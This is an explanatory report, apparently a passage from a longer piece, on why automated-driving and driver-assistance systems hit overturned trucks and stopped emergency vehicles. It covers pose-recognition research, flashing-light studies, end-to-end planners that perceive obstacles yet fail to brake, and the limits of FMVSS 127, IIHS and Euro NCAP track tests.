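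In 44 of the 222 crashes, a Tesla on Autopilot "veered suddenly", and in 31 it "failed to stop or yield"; together these make up only a third of the total. *WSJ investigation uncovers alarming flaws in Tesla's Autopilot leading to crashes* reports that the second group included the most severe crashes, and it connects the newspaper's analysis to the Fontana crash. Failures to stop or yield were 14 percent of the Journal's crashes, whereas frontal collisions with avoidable obstacles were 45 percent of the 467 crashes that NHTSA sorted. These figures don't conflict, because the categories differ and the Journal's sample depended on which state reports it could match. Neither figure counts crashes into overturned trucks separately.

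The recovered data are more valuable than the counts because they record what the software was doing. But the sample is skewed, since salvaged cars have usually been in bad crashes. The Journal attributed the crashes to both hardware and software problems, including slow algorithm updates and poor camera calibration.

Calibration matters because a camera measures angles, not distances. One way for software to estimate the distance $d$ to an obstacle is from the angle $\alpha$ below the horizon at which the obstacle meets the road. For a camera at height $H_c$,

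$$d = \frac{H_c}{\tan\alpha}$$

With the camera 1.4 m above the road, the base of an obstacle 60 m away appears 1.34 degrees below the horizon. If the camera's angle differs by 0.3 degrees from the one the software assumes, the software can measure 1.04 degrees instead and place the obstacle at 77 m. At 110 km/h, a car covers the 17 m difference in just over half a second. An error like this would delay braking for any obstacle, so it can't explain why overturned trucks in particular are difficult.

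### Why a truck on its side is a hard target

In Taiwan, the truck lay across the road with its roof towards the traffic. In that position, a box truck with a body 7 m long, 2.4 m wide and 3.2 m tall presents a blank panel 7 m wide and 2.4 m high, with the wheels on the far side. At 100 m, the panel covers about 100 by 35 pixels for a camera with 1,280 pixels across a 50-degree view, which is large enough to see. But it shows none of the rear doors and lamps that a network probably learned from.

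A flat panel can be a poor radar target too. At the radar's wavelength of about 4 mm, a smooth metal sheet acts much like a mirror. If a sheet 60 m away is angled even 3 degrees away from the car, its main reflection passes about 6 m to one side of the car. The truck's frame and edges still scatter some energy back, but probably less than the bumper, door frames and axles at the rear of an upright truck.

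The way developers describe vehicles also cannot show that one has tipped over. A solid object can rotate in three ways: yaw (turning left or right), pitch (nose up or down) and roll (tipping to one side). Public driving datasets generally record only yaw. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) describes each object by its position, width, length, height and yaw angle. The Waymo Open Dataset, presented in *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2019), uses an "upright bounding box" with a single heading angle. *Boreas* (2022), a dataset recorded over several seasons, has the same seven numbers per box.

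For ordinary traffic, this is a sensible economy. Cars hardly ever roll or pitch by more than a few degrees, and every additional angle is one more thing for a network to get wrong. But an annotator who has to draw an upright box around a truck that has rolled by an angle $\rho$ must change the truck's dimensions instead. If the truck is $w$ wide and $h$ tall, the smallest upright box around it measures

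$$w' = w\,|\cos\rho| + h\,|\sin\rho|, \qquad h' = w\,|\sin\rho| + h\,|\cos\rho|$$

| Position of the truck | Roll | Box width | Box height | Share of box the truck fills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upright | 0° | 2.4 m | 3.2 m | 100% |
| Leaning on a barrier | 45° | 4.0 m | 4.0 m | 49% |
| On its side | 90° | 3.2 m | 2.4 m | 100% |

When a truck has rolled 90 degrees onto its side, the box's width and height are swapped. The box fits exactly, but the label describes an upright truck that is wider than it is tall, and none of its seven numbers shows that the truck has fallen over. A truck leaning at 45 degrees gets a box that is half empty. The nuScenes labels also have attributes that can mark a pedestrian as sitting or lying down and a vehicle as moving, stopped or parked, but none marks a vehicle as overturned.

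The swap can affect braking if software uses apparent size to judge distance. Suppose it uses a height of 3.2 m for all box trucks, but one on its side is only 2.4 m tall. The software will overestimate the distance by a third, placing a truck that is 60 m away at 80 m. Good software would check this estimate against other cues, such as where the truck meets the road and how fast it grows in the image.

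The upright box probably contributes little to the problem. A planner that receives this box for a truck on its side has the information it needs to stop, since the box covers the right patch of road. The truck's odd heading shouldn't mislead the planner in the way the towed pickup's may have misled Waymo's software, because a vehicle with zero speed stays where it is whichever way it points. The nuScenes benchmark would even give a detector credit for finding the truck with the wrong dimensions. Caesar and colleagues count a detection as a match if its centre is close enough to the true centre on the ground, a rule they chose so that size and orientation don't affect the result.

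A shortage of examples is probably the greater difficulty. The nuScenes team recorded 15 hours of driving in Boston and Singapore and selected 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each, favouring rare objects and dangerous situations. Even with that selection, the scenes total only about five and a half hours of city driving and would include an overturned truck only by luck. Tesla trains on far more data from its customers' cars and has not published its label format, so the public datasets are evidence of a common convention in the field, but not of what went wrong in either crash.

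### Undetected, discarded or detected too late

The car's software may never have detected the truck in Taiwan, may have detected and discarded it, or may have detected it too late. These failures look alike on the road because in each case the car holds its speed until it hits the truck or brakes at the last moment. They would be easy to tell apart in the car's logs, where the truck would be missing, present from early on but not treated as an obstacle, or absent until the last second or two.

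The video rules out only that the software recognised the truck in good time and braked for it. It also makes it very unlikely that the truck was too poorly lit to detect. It doesn't show whether the driver had switched Autopilot off or was pressing the accelerator, which overrides the car's braking. The public evidence on the Fontana crash rules out even less, because darkness may have been a cause and the police withdrew their statement about Autopilot.

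If Autopilot was on in the Taiwan crash, a reasonable guess is that it detected the truck late. In most of the emergency-vehicle crashes that NHTSA examined, Teslas from the same period gave a collision warning just before impact, so their software had usually detected something by then. But the back of a fire engine has far more recognizable features than a blank truck roof, so the software could also have missed the truck completely.

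It isn't clear whether it mattered that the trucks were on their sides. Teslas have also hit upright fire engines, and Fords have hit ordinary cars stopped in a lane. A truck's orientation mattered only if the car would have braked for the same truck standing upright in the same place. Testing this requires an experiment that changes only the truck's orientation.

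## Laboratory experiments on recognising objects in unusual poses

Computer graphics let an experimenter show a neural network the same truck upright and overturned, with everything else in the picture unchanged. Researchers have run experiments like this since 2018, using *pose* to mean an object's position and orientation relative to the camera. The first results were alarming, but networks have improved a lot since then, and the newest experiments suggest that recognising the object may no longer be the main difficulty.

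### Thirty objects turned at random

In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) used detailed 3D models of 30 objects found in traffic, 20 of them vehicles. They were concerned with driving, and cited a fatal Tesla crash that had been attributed to a white truck being hard to see against a bright sky. They mainly tested Inception-v3, a Google network that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. It named the objects correctly in 83 percent of ordinary views. The researchers then gave each object random positions and random rotations about all three axes. For the median object, the network was right in 3.09 percent of these poses. Changing the lighting made little difference. Between them, the 30 objects received 990 of the 1,000 possible labels.

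Those figures come from random sampling. Alcorn and colleagues also searched for poses that would produce a particular wrong answer (a fire engine labelled as a fireboat, say). They looked for

$$\mathbf{w}^* = \arg\max_{\mathbf{w}} f_t\big(R(\mathbf{w};\phi)\big)$$

where $\mathbf{w}$ is the pose, given by three numbers for position and three for rotation, and $\phi$ is everything that stays fixed, such as the object's shape and the lighting. $R$ draws the picture, and $f_t$ is the probability that the network gives to the wrong label $t$. The search changes each number slightly, redraws the picture and checks whether that probability rises or falls. It then takes a small step in the direction that raises it, and repeats this 100 times. It typically reached the chosen label in 92 percent of attempts, against 78 percent for a random search.

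The team also started from poses that the network got right and changed one number at a time. The smallest turn that caused an error was typically 8 to 10 degrees. Each figure is the smallest harmful turn among 100 random ones, and some starting poses were already odd because they came from the random sample, so the result doesn't mean that a truck leaning by 8 degrees becomes unrecognisable.

Most of the misleading poses also caused errors in other networks. Alcorn and colleagues tested YOLOv3, an object detector trained on different pictures, on poses that Inception-v3 had got wrong with high confidence. It got 75.5 percent of them wrong. The researchers had selected pictures known to mislead a network, so this figure isn't YOLOv3's error rate over all poses.

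Retraining helped only with the objects used in it. After another network, AlexNet, was trained on random poses of the 30 objects, its error rate on them fell from 99.67 to 6.7 percent, but it was still wrong 89.2 percent of the time on seven new objects from the same categories. It had apparently learned how those 30 objects look from all sides, but hardly anything about how vehicles in general look when they turn over.

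### Why "97 percent wrong" overstates the risk on the road

Most of the poses that Inception-v3 got wrong are ones no driver will ever meet. Every rotation angle was equally likely, so the chance that a vehicle ended up within 15 degrees of upright in both pitch and roll was only

$$2 \times \left(\frac{30}{360}\right)^2 \approx 1.4\%$$

(The factor of two arises because half-turns in both pitch and roll leave a vehicle upright but facing the other way.) Nearly every vehicle on a real road is within that range.

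The experiment also placed the object at random distances from the camera, so it was often small in the picture, and most of the network's correct answers were for nearby objects. The background was a plain colour, without a road or other context that might have helped. The labels were 1,000 narrow categories, so calling a garbage truck a tow truck counted as an error, though a car should brake for either.

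The 3.09 percent figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often a car would fail to recognise a vehicle. It is more useful as evidence that good accuracy on ordinary photographs, which mostly show upright objects from convenient angles, is a weak guide to accuracy on other views.

### Larger training sets

In *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, Abbas and Deny (2022) ran a test closer to conditions on the road. They rotated 17 objects, including a fire engine, a garbage truck and a tractor, about one axis at a time, and usually showed them against a real background. The 38 networks tested were on average 29.5 percentage points less accurate on unusual poses than on objects within 10 degrees of upright. The accuracy of the best network, Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2, fell by 14.5 points. The type of network made little difference, but training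 on hundreds of millions of pictures helped a good deal if the network was large enough.

Accuracy was lowest at 90 degrees, the angle of a truck on its side. The best networks also did worse when only the object was rotated than when the whole picture was, apparently because the object no longer matched its background, as happens when a truck overturns on a level road.

A distant overturned truck is both turned and small, and the two difficulties compound. Abbas and Deny found that a simple product predicted the accuracy of most networks when they changed both rotation and size:

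$$p_{\text{both}} = p_{\text{turned}} \times p_{\text{resized}}$$

A network that is right 80 percent of the time under each change alone would be right about 64 percent of the time under both. The best network reached 75 percent.

Performance dropped less on real objects. On videos that people filmed while walking around household and street objects, the average network scored only 5.2 points lower than on ordinary photographs of the same categories. But someone walking around a bench never sees it upside down, so those videos probably contain few of the hardest poses.

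### People need time too

In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) gave people and machines the same test to check whether people also fail on such pictures. They made 147 pictures of 51 objects, some upright and some turned, and asked which of two names fitted each picture. Half of the 24 people saw each picture for 40 milliseconds and the other half for 150. A flickering noise pattern followed immediately to interrupt the brain's processing of the picture. All 24 then saw the same pictures again with no time limit, and took two seconds per picture on average.

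Guessing between two names gives an average score of 50 percent. If a viewer recognises a share $k$ of the objects and guesses the rest, the expected score is $p = k + (1-k)/2$, so $k = 2p - 1$. The last column below gives $k$ for the scores that Ollikka and colleagues reported.

| Viewer | Upright | Turned | Turned, corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% | 98% |
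| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% | 95% |
| People, 150 ms | 98.0% | 88.4% | 77% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% | 70% |
| SWAG (best pure vision network) | 100% | 70.1% | 40% |
| People, 40 ms | 90.2% | 69.8% | 40% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% | 25% |

The correction is rough, because the wrong name was often a tempting one. The researchers had used another network, EfficientNet, to choose the pictures, and it had got 45 of the 96 pictures of turned objects wrong, which biases the test against networks. But on the pictures of turned objects that EfficientNet got right, SWAG still scored only 82 percent, while people with enough time were almost perfect. The networks scored between 91 and 100 percent on objects turned by only 10 degrees.

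The effect of the time limit suggests that people recognise a turned object in more than one step. Earlier research indicates that signals travel mainly forwards through the visual system for about 80 milliseconds before later stages send signals back to earlier ones. A mask after 40 milliseconds would interrupt that feedback, which could explain why people did so much worse on turned objects than on upright ones. Alternatively, the brain may need longer to collect enough evidence about an unfamiliar view. Eye movements can't explain the improvement between 40 and 150 milliseconds, because they start too late. The pure vision networks in the test make a single forward pass, so more viewing time wouldn't improve their results.

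The networks tended to make the same mistakes as one another, but people who saw the images only briefly made different ones. For example, the networks mistook a stretcher for a matchstick, perhaps because of its thin legs, while most people recognised it even after seeing it for 40 milliseconds. Ollikka and colleagues think that people rely more on an object's overall structure, and networks more on its details.

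A driver usually has the extra time. A car at 110 km/h travels 61 m in two seconds, but the scenes in the emergency-vehicle crashes were visible for eight seconds on average.

### How far the gap has closed

Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model that takes both images and text, almost matched people in 2024. Ollikka and colleagues couldn't tell why. The model may have used the two names to reinterpret the picture, or its training data may have included more rotated objects. The data may even have included these particular objects, since the 3D models were available online. Other models that take both images and text did much worse, so accepting both wasn't enough.

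*Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa, 2026) suggests that learning from several views of a scene can close the gap between people and networks. The task was to pick the odd one out of three pictures, two showing the same object from different viewpoints and one showing a different object. On a scale where chance is 0 and perfection is 100 percent, people scored 78.9 percent and a network called VGGT scored 83.0 percent, which was not a statistically significant difference. VGGT had learned by predicting, from several pictures of each scene, how far away things were and where the camera had been. DINOv2, a network trained on single images that VGGT uses as its first stage, scored only 28.5 percent.

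That is encouraging for driving, because a moving car collects many views of every scene it passes. Those views wouldn't include a truck's roof unless the car had passed an overturned truck, but a network that has learned how solid shapes look from different sides should need fewer examples of overturned vehicles. Such examples are scarce. *Safety-Critical Learning for Long-Tail Events* (2025) presents labelled real footage of motorway accidents, including a vehicle overturning, but it contains only ten crash sequences. Roadside cameras and lidars recorded them, so they don't show the view from an approaching car.

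Widely used image models are still less reliable on objects seen from unusual angles. *Not all Views are Created Equal* (2024) examined nine of these models, including DINOv2, and found that their internal representations of an object became unstable at uncommon viewpoints.

Models are also much worse at judging how far an object has rotated than at noticing that it has rotated. *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026) tested nine open models that take images and text. They were right 84.2 percent of the time about whether an object had rotated, but only 39.2 percent of the time when placing the rotation in one of three broad ranges. Guessing would score 33.3 percent on that second task, and people scored 88.9 percent. Commercial models did better but showed the same pattern. *Seeing Isn't Orienting* (2026) also reports that models did 30 percent worse on tasks involving rotation than on identifying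 a fixed pose.

This weakness matters for a moving vehicle like the towed pickup, but it hardly matters for a truck lying still in the road. Networks trained for driving can make similar mistakes. In *Fail2Drive*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) parked familiar cars at odd angles in a driving simulator. Two of the networks they tested often predicted the usual parked orientation regardless of the real one. These networks sometimes steered around the car anyway.

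As of 2026, the best models are about as good as people at naming rotated objects and matching their shapes, but many models are still far worse than people at estimating the rotation. It is less clear what this means for cars on the road, because nobody seems to have published a test that shows a carmaker's own detector the same truck upright and overturned.

### Flashing emergency lights

The flashing lights on a fire engine parked across a lane also make it unfamiliar. In *PaniCar*, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) studied whether the lights themselves interfere with detection. The team came mainly from Ben-Gurion University in Israel, with a member from the Japanese company Fujitsu. Hope (2024) covered an earlier version of the work, called EpileptiCar, in *Self-Driving Cars Confused by Flashing Emergency Lights, Study Finds*.

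In the main experiment, the front camera of a 2023 Tesla Model 3 filmed a white Honda Civic fitted with red and blue emergency lights, for 15 seconds with the lights off and 15 seconds with them on. The researchers ran the video through four widely used object detectors. With the lights off, the detectors' confidence scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, stayed above 0.9. With the lights on, the scores fluctuated, and three detectors' scores dropped below 0.4, which may be too low to count as a detection. In the most extreme pair of frames, one detector's score was 0.98 with the lights off and 0.03 with them on.

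The team found similar swings with six other driver-assistance cameras and a phone. With one set of blue lights, the scores rose and fell about 1.3 times a second, the same rate as the lights, which is good evidence that the lights caused the swings. The effect depended on the lights. One detector still found the car with a confidence of 0.9 in 90 percent of frames across seven flash patterns from a blue set, but a fifth of its scores fell below 0.4 with a red and blue set. The effect appeared mainly in the dark. The same detector's lowest score was 0.59 in darkness, compared with 0.95 in bright daylight.

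Feldman and colleagues suspected that flashing lights had contributed to the Tesla crashes with emergency vehicles. Their experiments show that this is possible, but they had no access to Tesla's own detectors and instead used Tesla's camera with publicly available software. According to Ben-Gurion University's *Emergency Vehicle Lights Can Screw Up a Car’s Automated Driving System*, they weren't sure whether any carmaker uses the detectors they tested, and most systems might already cope with flashing lights. NHTSA told the team that it knew of some driver-assistance systems that had not responded appropriately to flashing emergency lights. Tesla replied that "adversarial modifications to the environment" fell outside its bug bounty programme, which doesn't address the problem, because a fire engine's flashing lights are not an attack.

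The timing suggests that the lights alone are unlikely to explain a crash. At 1.3 flashes a second, each cycle lasts 0.77 seconds, in which a car at 70 mph covers 24 m. The score recovers between flashes, so software that needed only one good frame would detect the vehicle within a cycle. The lights would do more harm if the software needed many good frames in a row, or if there were other problems too, such as a stationary-object filter. The two BlueCruise crashes also show that cars can hit stopped vehicles at night even when those vehicles have no emergency lights.

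### Still pictures, video and lidar

Most of the pose experiments used single pictures, but a car has a stream of them, which can help a great deal or hardly at all. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a stopped-car scenario in which the tracking software loses an object after the detector misses it nine times in a row, and five further misses lead to a crash. Suppose a detector misses an overturned truck in 30 percent of pictures. If the misses were independent, the chance of nine in a row would be $0.3^9$, or about 1 in 50,000. But successive frames look nearly identical, so a detector that misses the truck once is likely to miss it again. In the worst case, the detector misses the same 30 percent of overturned trucks in every frame, and video doesn't help.

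Feldman and colleagues added three common trackers to one of their detectors, but none made up for the detections lost to flashing lights. They had more success with a method that removes glare and retrains the detector on pictures with added emergency lights. It raised the average confidence by 0.20 for two of the detectors.

The pictures also leave out distance. Lidar measures shape directly, and a truck on its side reflects laser pulses about as well as an upright one, so none of the recognition scores above apply to a car that uses lidar. But a network still has to learn to use what the lidar measures. In the simulator tests by Gerstenecker and colleagues, one network, TransFuser++, had both a camera and lidar. It drove into unfamiliar obstacles that were plainly visible in the lidar data, without marking them as objects at all. It still did better with them than the other three leading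 networks, so the lidar probably helped somewhat. (Occupancy detection, which looks for filled space without naming what fills it, aims at this weakness.)

Another network in those tests, PlanT 2.0, received the exact position of every object from the simulator, but its score still fell by 69.5 percent when trucks, vans or hay bales blocked the whole road, compared with a familiar situation at the same place. It had learned how to respond to the obstacles in its training examples, and often did not stop for new arrangements of them. These results come from a simulator with imperfect graphics, and Gerstenecker and colleagues don't claim that the results carry over to real roads.

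### Recognising an obstacle and still hitting it

Two studies from late 2026 distinguish more directly between failing to recognise an object and failing to avoid it. *ReactBench-AD* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) inserted a pedestrian or a stationary car into real driving scenes, in the path of the car carrying the camera. An ordinary detector found the inserted objects in 99.3 percent of the front-camera images. Given the same scenes, six recent end-to-end driving models failed in most cases to plan a path that avoided the object. The results barely changed when the researchers left out scenes in which even hard braking could not have prevented a collision.

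Two of the models, versions of NVIDIA's Alpamayo, write out their reasoning before they plan. For pedestrians, they usually wrote that the car should slow down or stop, and then planned a path on which it didn't slow down enough. But one version described the inserted car as stationary in only 33 percent of cases and the other in 24 percent, probably because the car ahead is nearly always moving in ordinary traffic.

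Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, tested one of the Alpamayo models in a simulator and came close to the experiment that the overturned-truck crashes call for. They placed a stopped vehicle 8 m ahead and turned it from facing along the lane to standing broadside across it. The share of cases in which the model wrote that it had to stop rose from 10.4 to 99.0 percent. In this case, the unfamiliar orientation made the danger easier to recognise, perhaps because a vehicle standing sideways can't be mistaken for one driving ahead. But the distance that the model planned to travel changed by only 0.41 m. (Turning the vehicle also changes other things about the picture, such as how much of it the vehicle fills, so Cercola and colleagues treat this as supporting evidence.)

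The researchers traced the problem to how the model uses its inputs. A simple test on the model's internal data could detect almost perfectly whether an obstacle was present, but the planned distance depended mostly on how fast the car had been going. Removing the record of the car's recent speed changed the plan roughly ten times as much as blanking out the cameras. The failure persisted when the model could replan as it approached. With a stationary vehicle placed 40 m ahead, front collisions rose from about one run in four to about four in five, though gentle braking would have been enough to avoid them.

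This is a different fault from the one Alcorn and colleagues found in 2018, and it seems easier to repair. When Cercola and colleagues fed the obstacle's exact position into the planning step, the share of planned paths that hit an obstacle fell from 58.1 to 14.5 percent without retraining. Theodoridis and colleagues retrained only the path-planning part of another model, using scenes with inserted obstacles. The model then also braked for animals, which were not among those obstacles. They tested it on real pictures of a nearly stationary vehicle ahead, altering the car's recorded speed to make a collision imminent. Retraining raised the share of safe plans in this test from 6.8 to 54.2 percent. Some of the remaining failures were probably unavoidable, because the warning was sometimes as short as half a second.

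## Track tests and what their target vehicles look like

Experiments with pictures and simulators show what a network can recognise, while track tests measure whether a production car stops. A driver or a robot drives the car towards a target at a set speed, and instruments record when the warning sounds, how hard the car brakes and whether it touches the target. The target's shape, angle and motion matter because manufacturers gain nothing in ratings or legal compliance from handling a configuration that nobody tests.

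### How a braking test works

Most programmes use a soft target because the car being tested may hit it. The target is typically made of foam panels under a printed skin, on a platform low enough to drive over. It has to resemble a car to every kind of sensor, so NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, the 2024 rule on automatic braking, covers its dimensions, radar reflectivity and appearance in visible and near-infrared light (which lidar commonly uses). The text of the rule, eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, also limits flutter in the skin to 10 mm.

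The tests are this precise because US law requires safety standards to be practicable and stated in objective terms. NHTSA therefore needs tests that give the same result each time, which favours simple scenes. The car approaches in a straight line on a dry track, and never towards a low sun. No sign or bridge may hang over its path, and nothing else may stand within 7.4 m on either side.

A test with a lone target on an empty track removes the clutter that led designers to filter out stationary objects. Stopping in such a test is therefore weak evidence that a car can tell a parked fire engine from an overhead sign beyond it.

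When the target is stopped or moving steadily, the measured approach begins five seconds before the collision would occur, at a distance of

$$L_0 = 5.0 \times (v_{car} - v_{target})$$

For a car travelling at 80 km/h towards a stopped target, that is 111 m. With a one-second delay and braking at 8 m/s², the car needs 53 m to stop, so its software has about 2.6 seconds to recognise the target and still avoid contact. The target is in the lane the whole time, whereas the truck at Delray Beach, by the earlier estimate, entered the car's lane only 2.8 seconds before impact.

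### Crossing targets after the Williston crash

NHTSA ran track tests on a Tesla Model S and a 2015 Mercedes C300 as part of its defect investigation into the 2016 Williston crash. According to the NTSB, the Tesla's emergency braking avoided most rear-end collisions, and its cruise control generally braked hard enough to avoid them too. But neither the Tesla nor the Mercedes responded effectively to a target that crossed its path or turned left across it.

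NHTSA had known for years that such crashes were hard to test. In 2007, it began a project to develop tests for automatic braking. The project identified eight types of crash between vehicles but could not validate tests for the two closest to the Williston crash, straight crossing paths and left turns across a path.

Timing is probably part of the difficulty. In a rear-end test, the target stays in the lane, so it hardly matters if the car arrives a little late. In a crossing test, both vehicles have to reach the same point at the same moment. Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026), from the European safety-rating programme, measures the error as

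$$\Delta t = \frac{d_{car}}{v_{car}} - \frac{d_{target}}{v_{target}}$$

where each $d$ is the remaining distance to the intended collision point. A target 4 m long that crosses at 30 km/h passes any given point in about half a second. An error of a few tenths of a second can therefore turn a collision into a near miss, in which a car that doesn't brake has done nothing wrong.

### The US braking rule

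NHTSA issued its automatic braking rule, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) 127, in May 2024 to address rear-end and pedestrian crashes, and estimated that it would save at least 362 lives a year. The rule describes automatic braking as a system that detects imminent collisions with "vehicles, objects, and road users". But it requires braking only for pedestrians and a "lead vehicle", which it defines as "a vehicle test device facing the same direction" and ahead in the same lane.

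That definition excludes a crossing trailer and a pickup towed backwards. A fire engine parked diagonally doesn't fit it either, and in the tests with a stopped target, the target's centreline has to match the car's path. The car must avoid all contact with the target at any speed NHTSA selects from these ranges:

| Target | Car's speed if the driver doesn't brake | Car's speed if the driver brakes |
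|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 10 to 80 km/h | 70 to 100 km/h |
| Moving at 20 km/h | 40 to 80 km/h | 70 to 100 km/h |
| Braking at 0.3 to 0.5 g | 50 or 80 km/h | 50 or 80 km/h |

In the runs with driver braking, the driver presses the pedal about one second after the warning. The rule requires the system to work at speeds up to 145 km/h, but its track tests for vehicles ahead go only up to 100 km/h (62 mph) and all take place in daylight. A car could therefore pass every test in the table and still fail in the conditions of the fatal BlueCruise crashes, in which two Fords hit stopped cars in the dark at more than 70 mph and neither driver braked.

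The rule also limits false braking. In one test, the car approaches a steel plate like those used to cover road works, and any automatic braking must add less than 0.25 g to the deceleration from the driver's own braking.

Manufacturers have until September 2029 to comply, but that date may change. Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026), in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, report that the main industry group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, challenged the rule in court in January 2025 and that the case has been on hold since February 2025. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for large manufacturers to September 2031. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* says that 2025 models had difficulty consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light in preliminary tests. The agency also asked for data on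 false braking. Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, reports that a campaign group, Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, called the proposal an "unnecessary delay".

None of this tests how a driverless car handles the whole driving task. A federal regulatory agenda published by OMB, the White House budget office, lists a plan for NHTSA to seek comment on tests of the whole task. These would also have to be "objective, practicable, and repeatable", which could again favour simple scenes.

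### Motorcycles and trailers in the Insurance Institute's tests

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, first tested automatic braking at 12 and 25 mph using a target that represented a car. By the end of 2022, every car it tested earned the top rating. Its revised test, introduced in April 2024, runs at 31, 37 and 43 mph and adds a motorcycle target and a real semitrailer. Of the first ten small SUVs tested this way, IIHS (2024) rated only one good and two acceptable.

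IIHS places the car and motorcycle targets in the centre of the lane or offset to one side, but doesn't angle them. The trailer is always centred and seen from behind. Because it is a real trailer, the driver has to steer away before impact, so IIHS can score the warning but not the braking.

A warning counts as timely if it comes at least 2.1 seconds before the projected impact. With only that much warning, a driver who takes 2.5 seconds to react, as assumed earlier, would hit the trailer before braking. Warnings make up only a third of the maximum score, and the trailer runs count only toward that third. A good rating is therefore not evidence that a car will brake by itself for the back of a trailer, let alone its side.

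IIHS's *Automakers make big strides in front crash prevention* (2025) reports that 22 of the latest 30 vehicles had earned a good or acceptable rating by February 2025. Vehicles most often had trouble with the motorcycle target. Every vehicle rated poor hit the centred motorcycle target at 31 mph, though these vehicles gave timely warnings in most runs with the car and the trailer.

IIHS called this progress rapid, whereas NHTSA's administrator said in November 2026 that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". Both can be right because they used different standards. IIHS tests at speeds up to 43 mph and gives credit for slowing down. NHTSA's rule requires cars to avoid all contact at up to 50 mph without help from the driver, and it also covers pedestrians in the dark.

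### Turned and crossing targets in Europe

ETSC's *Euro NCAP* (2026) describes the 2026 changes to Euro NCAP's voluntary rating as its most significant overhaul in over a decade. The car target still represents an ordinary car, but it appears in more positions than in the American tests. The car under test may approach the target from behind, meet it head-on, cross its path at a junction or turn in front of it.

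In the turning test, the car under test travels at only 10 to 25 km/h and the oncoming target at 30 to 60 km/h. The roles were reversed at Williston, where the truck turned and the Tesla went straight. The test with straight crossing paths is closer to the Delray Beach crash. But a soft target car is solid almost down to the road, while the middle of a trailer's side has open space beneath it, so a system that brakes for the target may not brake for a trailer.

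Euro NCAP also has a version of the rear-end test in which the target is turned relative to the approaching car. Slides on recording test data by ISO-MME give an example of 15 degrees to either side. From far away, the rear makes up this share of a vehicle's visible width:

$$\frac{w\cos\theta}{w\cos\theta + l\sin\theta}$$

Here $w$ is the vehicle's width, $l$ its length and $\theta$ the angle. The share is about 61 percent for a car 1.7 m wide and 4 m long turned by 15 degrees, and about 32 percent for a fire engine 2.5 m wide and 9 m long parked at 30 degrees. The turned target resembles the fire engine more than an unturned one would, but it still looks mostly like the back of a car.

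Euro NCAP tests driver assistance separately. Its *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance* (2026) specifies the same car target, and its *Data Acquisition and Assessment Criteria Calculation* (2026) lists a "cut-out" test for cruise control. In a cut-out test, the car ahead leaves the lane and reveals a slower or stopped car, much as a swerving car did in the BlueCruise crash in Philadelphia.

Euro NCAP adds variations that it calls "robustness layers" to discourage designs that work only under ideal conditions. Its *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) describes dozens of variations for laboratories to use when they check manufacturers' claims. Those for frontal collisions involve pedestrians and cyclists, with additions such as a rubbish bin, a row of bollards or the headlights of a stopped car. These additions make the setting less familiar but leave the person or bicycle in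 an ordinary position. The list is public and includes details such as the diameters of the poles, so manufacturers can prepare for each variation.

### Which configurations the programmes test

| Configuration | FMVSS 127 | IIHS | Euro NCAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car stopped, aligned with the lane | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Car stopped at an angle | No | No | Yes |
| Car crossing | No | No | Yes |
| Trailer seen from behind | No | Warning only | No |
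| Trailer crossing | No | No | No |
| Overturned vehicle | No | No | No |
| Vehicle towed backwards | No | No | No |
| Emergency lights on | No | No | No |

Euro NCAP's head-on tests show the front of an approaching car, and its rear-end tests include a car moving in the same direction as the test vehicle. The towed pickup in Phoenix combined these features, because its front faced the Waymo cars while it moved in the same direction as they did.

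"No" in the table means only that a car's rating or legal compliance doesn't depend on that configuration. A car might still handle it well, and a manufacturer may test it privately.

### Whether manufacturers tune their systems to the tests

The most direct evidence comes from tests by IIHS and Transport Canada, which drove five models from 2021 and 2022 towards 19 different vehicles and targets at 31 to 44 mph. All five had the top rating in IIHS's original test. IIHS's *Better detection of large trucks, motorcycles would improve front crash prevention* (2023) reports that the cars gave a warning in about nine of ten runs with the standard car target, fewer than eight in ten with a fire engine, a school bus and two kinds of trailer, and about seven in ten with motorcycle targets.

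Motorcycles are small and narrow, which may explain their result even if the software wasn't tuned to the test. A fire engine's size should make it easier to detect, so the lower figure suggests the software had learned too narrow an idea of what a vehicle looks like. But it could have learned that from traffic as easily as from the test, because cars mostly follow other cars. IIHS says the struck vehicle is a passenger vehicle in 97 percent of rear-end crashes.

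Other results from the same study count against the idea that manufacturers had tuned their systems to one foam car. Warning rates were statistically equivalent for most other targets, including a real BMW X5, a Ford F-250 pickup and a Nissan Altima. The benefits also extend to real vehicles the original test left out. Among cars from model years 2016 to 2020, front crash prevention was associated with 53 percent fewer rear-end crashes with passenger vehicles, 38 percent fewer with medium or heavy trucks and 41 percent fewer with motorcycles.

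Manufacturers seem to develop their systems to the level a test rewards. Every car had the top rating in the old test, most of the first ten did badly in the harder one, and most of the next thirty did well within ten months. The comparison is imperfect because the first ten were all small SUVs, while the later group included many larger and more expensive models. Some companies also had good and poor results at the same time. In 2025, Kia's EV9 and Sorento were rated good and its Seltos poor, which suggests that the results depended on what Kia fitted to each model rather than on what its engineers knew how to build.

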